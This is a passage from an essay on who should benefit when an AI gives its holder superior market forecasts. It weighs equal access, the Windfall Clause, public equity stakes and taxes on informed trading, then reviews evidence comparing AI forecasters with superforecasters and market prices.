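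The result depends on several assumptions. The model assumes that all analysts face the same research cost, so they leave readily when profits fall. If research were much cheaper for some than for others, fewer would leave, and the holder might improve the price. The model also assumes that traders are large enough to move prices and know it. The economist Thomas George found the opposite result in a model where traders take prices as given. Fishman and Hagerty think their own assumption is more realistic, and cite a study of 320 people whom the SEC prosecuted for insider trading. On days when these people traded, their orders typically made up 11% of all trading in the share, and the average was 42%. The model also has only one round of trading. If trading continued for weeks before the truth came out, a lone holder's orders would reveal more of what it knew.

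Fishman and Hagerty expect the damage mainly in large companies, which many analysts follow, and the benefit mainly in small ones. They also compare a market where the insider trades with one where the law forbids it. A company's managers learn about its business whether or not they can trade, but a fund that could not trade on an AI's forecasts might never build the AI.

### What would have to be equal

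The most complete form of equal access would give everyone the forecast itself, free and at the same moment, and nobody would need skill or equipment to benefit from it. But people can't all act at the same moment. At 10:00 on 16 April 1964, Texas Gulf began reading reporters a statement announcing its ore find. One of its directors, Francis Coates, called his broker shortly before 10:20, and the news reached the Dow Jones tape at 10:54. The Second Circuit held that he should have waited until the public could reasonably be expected to have the news. With an AI forecast the gap would be milliseconds, and traders with the fastest machines would get most of the remaining advantage. Someone also has to decide which questions the AI answers. A daily forecast of the oil price does little for a farmer who needs to know about rainfall in one valley.

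Equal access to the model would let the farmer ask about his own valley, but users would still differ in computing power and data. A bank could query the model about every listed company every minute, while the farmer could afford a few questions a day. The model would also forecast better for someone who could buy satellite pictures of every field.

Du and Tang (2025) found in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* that skill and supporting tools matter too. They asked six AI models the same 432 questions about figures in US company reports, such as total assets or profit margins, and varied how the models received the material. The models gave correct and properly supported answers 47.2% of the time when an ordinary keyword search picked out passages from the report, and 58.8% of the time with a search that kept the tables intact. They scored 99.5% when they received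 exactly the facts they needed, and surrounding those facts with more than 1,600 words of other material from the same report made no real difference.

The keyword search missed a necessary figure in about 18% of the questions. In another 35%, the search found the figure, but the models declined to answer, got the number wrong or failed to support it. Du and Tang conclude that "identical model access is not identical processing access". They describe a person's effective access as the better of what she can get by reading and what her machines can get for her, minus the burden of using that channel and checking the results. Giving two people the same model equalises only part of their effective access.

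The experiment doesn't measure forecasting, because the answers to its questions were already in the reports. Its models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind the current ones, and a better model may need less help finding information in a document. But the experiment does show that one user could get twice as many right answers as another under a rule that gives everyone the same model. Legislators who want equal results would therefore have to give everyone the same forecasts, though the same model might be enough if they want a fair contest in which people compete over how well they use it.

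### Incentives, skill and the meaning of fairness

The most serious objection comes from Grossman and Stiglitz's point that research has to earn some profit. In Fishman and Hagerty's model, that profit shrinks as more traders have the same forecast. Suppose several traders all know the exact value of a share and nobody else is doing research. Nine of them together earn 60% of what a single one would earn, and 99 together earn only 20%. The price also becomes more accurate, with 10% of the uncertainty left when there are nine traders and 1% when there are 99. So if the maker of a perfect forecasting model could charge customers no more than their trading profits, it would earn the most by having no customers and trading on the forecasts itself. Equal access is therefore unlikely to come about on its own if trading is the only source of revenue.

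Waiting for the holder to publish won't work either. Fishman and Hagerty show that a trader who may either buy or sell always does better by withholding some information. Such a trader can profit from good news and from bad, so the dealer has no single worst case to assume when the trader stays silent. In some other settings, silence is revealing because buyers assume the worst about a seller who won't answer.

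Defenders of equal access can reply that people often have reasons besides trading to produce information. Texas Gulf drilled because it wanted a mine, and would have done so even if its officers had never bought a share. An AI company with a general-purpose model could rent it to farmers and shipping firms, who would pay for better planning even if every trader had the same forecasts. Governments already pay for weather forecasts and give them away. Fishman and Hagerty add that making an insider publish produces more accurate prices than banning the insider from trading, provided the duty to publish doesn't stop the insider from collecting the information. These replies work for forecasts that somebody would make anyway, but they do little to answer the objection when a fund would build a forecasting system only to trade, unless someone else pays for the system.

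Another objection is that markets have always rewarded people for being cleverer than others. Analysts with equal access to a model could still compete on skill, by asking better questions and making better use of the answers. But the more the model can do by itself, the less an analyst's skill matters. If even the best trader can't improve on the model's forecasts, a rule that protects the rewards of skill will in practice protect whoever owns the model.

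Krawiec doubts that appeals to fairness can decide such questions. She observes that neither the courts nor Congress nor the SEC has clearly explained what the ban on insider trading is for, or why it covers some trades and not others. She thinks regulators who want to limit such trading should have to weigh its costs against its benefits instead of relying on "amorphous notions of fairness or investor harm". Her complaint is fair as far as the court decisions go, since the Second Circuit never said how equal "relatively equal access" had to be.

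Brudney's test is more definite. It is hard to apply to a holder because one word in it is ambiguous, but a legislature could define that word. Fishman and Hagerty don't mention fairness, and their argument can be weighed against the costs as Krawiec asks. On their reasoning, the case for equal access is strongest in markets that many analysts still follow but would abandon because of a holder, and weakest for a small company or obscure crop that nobody was studying before the holder came.

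## The view that the gains should be shared

On this view, whoever holds the AI may keep its forecasts private and trade on them, but much of the profit should go to other people. This avoids one weakness of equal access, since a forecast earns most when only one trader has it. People choosing the rules without knowing whether they would have the AI might be about as happy with a share of the profit as with the forecasts. But someone has to decide how much money to take, collect it and choose who receives it.

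### Grounds for a claim on the profits

*Democratising AI* (2023) defends profit-sharing partly as compensation for the people whose work AI systems learn from, since the training data took centuries of human effort to produce. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues argue that the public also pays for much of the basic research, the education of engineers and the infrastructure that AI companies need.

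The switchgrass investor also used papers that other people wrote, but hardly anyone thinks he owes them a share. One difference is that competition limits most analysts to an ordinary return, so most of the value of the public knowledge they use passes to everyone else, while someone whose AI system has no rivals keeps that value. The argument from shared inputs is therefore strongest for profits beyond those needed to get the system built.

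Luck can also determine who gains the lead. Suppose five laboratories have similar staff and budgets and read the same papers, and one happens to find the training method that puts it far ahead. Its owners worked no harder than the other four groups. Investors need a prize large enough to cover the four failed attempts as well as the successful one, but that doesn't justify a larger prize.

Unlike those investors, the people who lose money to the winner did not choose to enter the contest, and some of them never trade at all. A baker may pay more for flour this month because a holder has bought wheat ahead of a bad harvest. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about AI in general in a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, where they argue that humanity at large will have borne the risks of developing it.

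The remaining reason to share the gains is that extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot of it. Economists often assume that equal percentage changes in income matter equally. If so, $1,000 means as much to someone living on $10,000 a year as $1 million does to someone living on $10 million. Taking $1 million from the second person and dividing it among a thousand people like the first would do roughly a thousand times as much good as harm. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that redistribution can weaken the incentive to earn. The argument from money's declining value also applies to someone who got rich selling shoes, so it supports taxing the rich in general, while the other reasons apply specifically to the holder.

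### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises, before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to give part of them away if they come. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against the world's total economic output and treat 1% of that output in a year as the threshold for a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit within that band that the company gives away |
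|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a holder makes $3 trillion in profit in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $400 billion on the last $2 trillion. In total it owes $409 billion, just under 14% of its profit. A holder that made $500 billion would owe $4 billion, and one that made $4 billion would owe nothing.

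The thresholds are very high for a trading business. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company O'Keefe and colleagues could find above the 0.1% line. Three separate funds that each made $90 billion would owe nothing, although their combined profit would be $270 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues present the schedule as a sketch, so one could lower the thresholds, but companies would then be less willing to sign.

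The small payments in the second band have a legal purpose, since a company that has paid 1% for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound. Signing early makes the promise cheap. A company with one chance in a hundred of owing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, decades from now, gives up something worth on the order of $1 billion today. O'Keefe and colleagues think this makes the promise lawful for American directors, who must act in the company's interest, because courts judge such decisions by their expected cost at the time. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook, then a small company, gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5 billion before tax.

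Companies might sign the Clause to please their staff and customers, or to head off harsher taxes. But investors may prefer a rival that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in shares, and could sell new investors a class of shares that gets paid first. They concede that if the bad incentives can't be avoided, the Clause may not be worth pursuing.

### Owning part of the holder

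Another way to share the gains is to let more people own the companies that make them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people all over the world invest in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Governments would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies.

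In his example, each share earns the same profit, but some carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. No country could hold more than a set limit, perhaps 20%. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

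Bostrom compares the open company with nationalisation by the United States, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. If every American owned an equal part of the project and nobody else owned any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Ownership of the open company would therefore be slightly more equal, but it would be extremely unequal in both cases. Bostrom describes the open company model as close to the status quo and says he does not propose it with great conviction.

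Selling shares to the public doesn't in itself transfer wealth to the public. If investors already expect a company's future profits to be worth $1 trillion, its shares will cost about $1 trillion in total, and the buyers can expect only an ordinary return. To transfer wealth, someone has to give the shares away or sell them below their value. Broad ownership at full price works more like insurance. A wheat farmer who owns shares in a company that holds such an AI gains on them in the years when the company does well, which may be the years when she loses to it in the wheat market.

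A private fund also has less reason than an AI company to admit outside investors, since a fund that wins nearly every bet soon has plenty of capital. The proposal is hard to reconcile with special taxes on forecasting profits, because Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose punitive taxes on the AGI company. He does count on ordinary taxes to spread the gains further.

### Taxing the profits from informed trading

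In *Insider Trading*, Estrada (1996) proposed that governments should permit insider trading and tax the profits. He compared this with a ban by simulating a market with three kinds of trader: insiders, outsiders with less accurate information of their own, and uninformed traders. A fourth group, workers, did not trade. In the main case, the government took half of the insiders' profits and spent the money on a public good that benefited all four groups equally.

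Liquidity was 21% lower than under the ban, and the uncertainty left in the price was 27% lower. Insiders and workers were better off, while outsiders and uninformed traders were worse off. The gains slightly outweighed the losses, partly because prices jumped less when the news came out and partly because nobody had to enforce a ban. The result reversed when insiders disliked risk more than the other traders.

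Outsiders and uninformed traders remained worse off than under the ban even when the tax was 100%, largely because Estrada gives a quarter of the revenue to workers, who lost nothing, and another quarter to the insiders. On his figures, a tax of about 94% would fully compensate the two groups that lost if they received all the revenue. The rate has to be that high because most of one trader's gains are another's losses.

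Estrada found that total welfare was highest with a tax of 100%, but he had to assume that insiders would keep trading even if they made no profit. His insiders also get their information free, as an executive might, while a holder has to build its system first. In the earlier example of a holder that spent $10 billion and then earned $4 billion a year for ten years, a tax of up to about 59% would still leave investors their 10% return. If only one such project in three succeeded, investors would expect less than 10% even without a tax. So a tax that fully compensated the losers would probably stop anyone from building a system solely to trade. A general-purpose AI company that had recovered its costs elsewhere could pay much more.

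Another use of taxes is to make the market itself work better. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, ask whether taxes and subsidies can get traders to learn the right amount and to trade on what they learn in the right way. In their model, very many small traders each decide how much to spend on research. Each then submits a schedule stating how much she would buy or sell at every price.

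Traders ignore two effects of trading on their own information that matter to society. Their trades make the price more useful to others, and ignoring this makes them respond too little to their information. Errors in their information also move the price and leave shares with the wrong people, and ignoring this makes them respond too much. The second effect is larger when traders buy less as the price rises, and the first is larger when they buy more.

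If everyone's information is already fixed, a tax can correct the balance. For a trader who buys *x* shares at price *p*, it takes the form

tax = (*δ*/2)*x*<sup>2</sup> − *t*<sub>0</sub>*x* + *t*<sub>p</sub>*px*

Most of the effect comes from the first term. When *δ* is positive, someone who trades twice as much pays four times as much under that term, which discourages large trades. When traders respond too little to their information, *δ* is negative and the term becomes a subsidy.

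The main theorem of Pavan and colleagues shows that when traders also choose how much to learn, no tax or subsidy based only on the price and how much each person trades can correct both the research and the trading, except in rare coincidences. Only one such scheme gets the trading right, apart from differences that don't affect incentives, and under it people misjudge what information is worth. If the government can verify what people spend on research, it can correct this by taxing or subsidising that spending directly. Otherwise it can let the tax rate depend on the total amount of trading. Traders don't know that total in advance, so better information also helps them predict their own tax, and the government can use this to adjust how much they learn.

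Pavan and colleagues also show that the best rate for a simple percentage tax on the value of each trade is zero. Traders already respond correctly to the price, and such a tax changes that response without changing how they respond to their own information.

These results do not rule out taxing a holder's profits, because profit depends on what the asset turns out to be worth and the theorem covers only taxes based on prices and quantities. The model has no dominant trader, and it adds up everyone's gains regardless of who receives them. It also assumes that traders share some of their errors. If their errors were entirely independent, the tax that corrected trading would also correct research. Funds that all rent the same AI model would presumably share many errors. The results do count against taxing every trade as a way to share a holder's gains, especially since uninformed traders would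 pay the tax too.

### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI made the best-known promise to limit profits. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* recounts that when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

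The cap lasted six years. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares instead. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor, valued them at about $130 billion and argued that the Foundation will have more to give away as the company grows. The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The essay *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and objects that the nonprofit previously held most of the claims on future profits.

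Unlike the cap, shares are worth something even if no windfall comes. But the change costs the nonprofit most if there is a windfall, which is the case the cap was meant for. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar of profit once investors had reached their limits. It now has a claim on about 26 cents of each, plus whatever the extra shares add.

More recent promises also involve shares. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, July 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US public funds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer of a 1% to 5% stake to start a fund that would share the returns with citizens.

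Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. As of 20 October, stockholders still had to approve this (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth nearly $50 billion. If the board agrees, the fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund*, 2026). Anthropic had said little about who would benefit. In the same week, Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026).

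These promises cover whole companies, so trading profits would count only to the extent that they raised the value of the shares. Several would benefit only Americans. A wheat farmer in Kenya who lost money to an American holder would get nothing from a fund for US citizens, and if the holder were a foreign government, she would have no claim on its profits either. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a main advantage of the Windfall Clause over taxes is that it could pay people in any country.

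### Whether the money would reach anyone

Governments can tax wages fairly easily because people work in a particular place and their employers report what they earn. Profits from forecasts are harder to tax because a forecast can be sent anywhere instantly. A holder could let a related fund in a low-tax country use its forecasts for a token fee, and the profits would then appear in that country.

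O'Keefe and colleagues answer several such tricks. A contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries. A company can't lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it must set aside what it owes. Selling the AI to a company outside the agreement doesn't help, since the sale price counts as profit. These answers work less well if the same few people own two companies with no common parent, and one gives its forecasts to the other.

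The AI's holder can also benefit from its forecasts in ways that don't look like trading. A grain company with a good harvest forecast can fill its warehouses early and report the gain as ordinary business profit. A fund that avoids a crash by not buying shares has no profit to report. Taxing all company profits at the same rate would cover the grain company's gain, but the tax would no longer target gains from forecasting.

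Giving the public shares in a company is a better defence against both problems. A public fund that owns 5% of the company gets 5% of every dividend, whatever the company calls the profit and wherever it earned it, so the managers couldn't cheat the fund without also cheating the other shareholders.

Another objection is that a dividend doesn't replace a market that people have left. A farmer who can no longer insure her crop at a reasonable price still bears the risk of a bad year, even if she receives a dividend. Estrada's model can't address this, because he assumes that uninformed traders go on trading as before. But the government could instead spend the money on making the market cheaper to trade in. In the example where a share is worth either $90 or $110 and one order in five comes from an informed trader, the spread was $4. If the government took half of the informed traders' profits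 and paid it to dealers, competition would narrow the spread to about $2.22, and closing it completely would take all of the profits.

OpenAI's profit cap shows how a promise to share a windfall can be dropped before the windfall arrives. Investors had a strong interest in removing the cap. SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion but could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, eWeek reports. The nonprofit that stood to receive the profits above the cap also controlled the company, so no independent recipient could refuse the change.

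Under the Windfall Clause, the recipient would be a separate organisation with a contract it could enforce in court. That would make the promise harder to drop, provided the company did not control the organisation. Handing over shares at the start is safer still, because the recipient then owns them and doesn't have to rely on a later payment. A tax doesn't need the holder's consent, but a later legislature can repeal it, and a holder with very large profits could spend some of them lobbying for repeal.

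## How large the AI lead is and how long it could last

All three positions assume that one holder's forecasts are far better than anyone else's. In late 2026 the best AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best people, and there is little evidence that they beat prices in busy markets. The companies that make the newest models are usually weeks or months ahead of everyone else.

### Scoring a forecast

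Researchers mostly compare forecasters by the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is off by 0.3 if it rains, for a score of 0.09, and by 0.7 if it stays dry, for a score of 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

If it really does rain on 70% of such days, her average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she had exaggerated and said 90%, it would have been 0.25, so the Brier score rewards people for giving the odds they believe. Even someone who knows the exact odds can't get to zero, because nobody can say which days will be dry.

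### AI against the best people

Superforecasters are people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match superforecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen, who was closer, expected one or two. On the institute's ForecastBench test, the best models at one point trailed superforecasters by 0.017 points on the Brier score, a measure of forecast error. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

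They seem to have done so by July, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from a start-up, Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Results like these are consistent with either a tie or a small lead.

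The comparison also relies on human forecasts from 2024, when the institute last questioned superforecasters. They answered different questions from the newest AI systems, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. It says this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Today's superforecasters may also do better than those of 2024, since many top forecasters now use AI for research.

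Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where people and bots answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring round, in which 173 bots forecast things like how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another.

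Metaculus scores the two teams by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities each assigned to the actual outcomes. The last column below shows what each score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? | Probability the bots gave the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
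| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

Two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart about 94% of the time, so the professionals' win in the summer is very weak evidence that they were better. Wilson reports that four of them individually beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. The change in the team score between spring and summer was also too small to distinguish from chance. The bots may have levelled off near the human level or be about to pass it. These are only the best bots, though. A team of all 274 bots that entered in the summer scored −12.08.

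Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. Alexander reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

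An AI that forecasts only as well as the best people can still give its owner a large advantage, because it is fast and cheap. De Neufville says a language model can do research that would take him a week in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A fund could get superforecaster-quality forecasts every morning on thousands of contracts, most of which no superforecaster has looked at. In neglected markets, that might be enough to beat the market price.

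### AI against market prices

A forecaster who always copies the market price gets the market's Brier score, which may be excellent, but can't make money by trading. A trader can, however, profit from forecasts that are less accurate than the market's. Suppose the price of a contract implies a 30% chance, an AI forecasts 50%, and such events happen 35% of the time. The AI's forecast is further off than the market's, but a trader who gives it a quarter of the weight and the price the rest will arrive at 35%, and can buy a contract worth 35 cents for 30 cents.

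In 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater found that its AI system, AIA Forecaster, matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the price in heavily traded prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the price gave more accurate predictions than the price alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price didn't reflect.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, found that leading general-purpose language models added almost nothing to the price in busy markets across 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026. Larger models did no better. Superforecasters did about ten times better in the one round for which their forecasts are public. Bridgewater built its system specifically for forecasting, which may explain why it did better than the models Vaticinus tested.

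There is also a dispute about whether the top systems on ForecastBench copy the market prices they are shown. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the current top systems do the same. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is reasonable.

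In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considered this significant because such questions often need judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some of them are easier. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster could approach with a sports database. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations and other problems where there is little data.

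Copying can't account for all of AI's success. Software generates the other ForecastBench questions from public data, such as economic statistics and counts of armed clashes, and they have no prediction-market price to copy. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The bots in FutureEval couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, although they could have looked up similar markets elsewhere. Doubt about copying is greatest for market questions, which are also the most similar to trading.

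AI from the start-up Samaya also predicted companies' quarterly earnings better than Wall Street analysts in 40 cases out of 50, according to Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*. That is far more than luck would explain, but investors' expectations may differ from the analysts' published estimates. If investors already expect a company to beat its estimate, someone who correctly predicts this can't profit from the prediction. Trading profits would be more direct evidence, but the best-known claims of such profits come from the founders of forecasting companies.

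### How much room is left

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software. They think chance affects such events so much that people are already near the limit of what anyone could predict.

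Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, answers that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Knowing how good the two teams were improved the statistical model by only 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4. So a gain that looks tiny can be large compared with everything else anyone knows about a match.

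World events also seem easier to predict than sport. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals score 0.13 Brier points better than a forecaster who always says 50%. The sports markets score only 0.04 better.

Alexander thinks AI is about 70% likely to go far beyond the best people instead of levelling off near them. He estimates the size of its eventual lead by supposing that it will be as large as some other gain. On his scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team under good conditions 40 to 50, and someone who is always right 100.

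| The gain that AI's gain is supposed to match | AI's score at its limit | Average probability it gives to the outcome that occurs, in a market standing at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| A team of star forecasters, Samotsvety, over professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

A chess program first beat the world champion in 1997, and Alexander says that today's programs could give a top player a head start worth 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns, about three times the gap between the champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore supposes that AI could beat Samotsvety by three times as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals.

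The percentages in the last column are easy to misread. A market standing at 50% has given 50% to whatever happens next, and an AI at the lowest of the three limits would have given it 54% on average. It doesn't follow that the AI would say 54% each time, since it would sometimes lean the wrong way. Suppose its probabilities are right on average, and it always differs from the market by the same amount. Then it would have to say either 64% or 36%, because

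0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

If a forecaster always gives its favoured outcome 64% and that outcome happens 64% of the time, it gives what actually happens 64% in those cases and 36% in the rest, an average of about 54%. An average of 56% corresponds to forecasts of about 67% or 33%, and an average of 62% to forecasts of nearly 75% or just over 25%.

For a trader these are large differences. Even at the lowest limit, she could pay 50 cents for contracts worth 64, at least until her own buying moved the price. In Brier terms the AI would score about 0.23 on such questions and the market 0.25. (The difference of 0.02 is the square of the 14-cent gap between the AI's forecast and the price, and the same relation holds whenever a forecaster knows everything in the price and more.)

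Alexander and his opponents may therefore disagree about accuracy less than they seem to. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a war may not care whether its chance is 50% or 64%, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call such a gain small. But it would matter a great deal to a fund that could trade on thousands of similar questions.

Alexander's estimates are rough, as he admits, and he relied on AI for some of the arithmetic. He gives no reason to expect AI's gain to match any of his three comparisons. Chess is the least convincing because it has no element of chance, so people's distance from perfect play is a poor guide to how predictable an election is. Some of his readers also objected that chess programs can practise by playing themselves millions of times. He fairly answers that this affects how hard a great forecaster would be to build, not how far people are from the limit.

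How far AI can outpredict people probably depends on the question. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend very little on chance, so someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost everything about it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about elections, they could therefore be wrong about jobs.

The FutureEval results are compatible with both views so far. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will look wrong if the bots start beating professionals by ten points a question, as professionals used to beat them. It will look much better if the score stays near zero for several years while AI keeps improving at other things.

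### What AI still forecasts badly

Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average clever person. They were working on a new test.

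A government choosing a policy needs to know what its choice would cause, which a conditional forecast may not show. If a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition, an accurate forecast may show that the economy does worse when the opposition wins, even though the win does no harm. The institute is studying how well AI handles this problem in *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can go back to a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with real elections.

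A fund can often do without such forecasts, since it mostly needs to know whether a price will rise. So a holder might be far ahead in trading well before it was any better at choosing policies.

Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One such miss is only weak evidence of bias, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market, so an investor who misjudges AI progress could lose a lot of money.

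### How far some AI users are ahead of others

A forecasting lead also depends on what AI everyone else can use. The most accurate forecasters are usually specialised systems, which combine language models with software that searches for news, breaks a question into smaller ones and averages several answers. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind these specialised systems.

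Metaculus's own simple bots give some idea of how much the extra software matters. They run a general model with a standard prompt and a news summary. Metaculus reports that the best one came first among all bots in early 2025, second in the following quarter and tenth that autumn. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten.

However, the specialised systems aren't especially hard to build. The winner that spring, GreeneiBot2, used news services and language models that anyone can pay for, according to its maker. The bot in eleventh place was open source, so anyone could copy it. A lead from this kind of software probably won't last long.

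A lead in the underlying model may last longer. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, but the most capable models are closed and available only through their makers. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on general tests in May. The gap was wider in First Proof's own test in October. The best system solved nine of ten problems, while every answer from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors. Reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than the leading model of the previous December, which would put it at least ten months behind. Neither figure measures forecasting, where the gap could be smaller because people can look up much of the information they need.

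Spending more on the same model can also give an advantage. In First Proof's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself for $36. A system built on the same model solved nine for $1,888.

Shah (2026) expects such costs to divide the market. In *The Frontier is Not for Everyone*, a note for Citadel Securities, a large dealer in US shares, Shah argues that most businesses will settle for cheaper models that are "good enough". The best models would then be worth their price mainly to firms with plenty of money, strong research teams and their own data. Other businesses would be choosing cheaper models, though, not barred from the best ones. Shah also mentions that OpenAI was considering a drastic price cut, which would let more people afford its models.

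Other gaps arise because some people get access to models earlier than others. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the US government use certain advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). Developers would also help choose "trusted partners" who get early access. A month is a short lead, but it would recur with each new model the order covers, and the same few organisations would get it every time if the list of partners didn't change.

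Developers have a financial reason not to restrict access for long. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that a model earns good margins only in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies approved by the government. This incentive would be weaker for a developer that could earn more by trading on its model's forecasts than by selling access to the model.

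Every developer has its newest model before anyone else does. One pre-publication reader of Alexander's August essay suspected that AI companies were already taking strategic advice from unreleased models, though Alexander says this reader had very little inside information. Outsiders can't measure this lead unless the developer submits the model for testing. If a company holds back a finished model for safety reasons but its staff keep using it, the delay also lengthens the company's forecasting lead.

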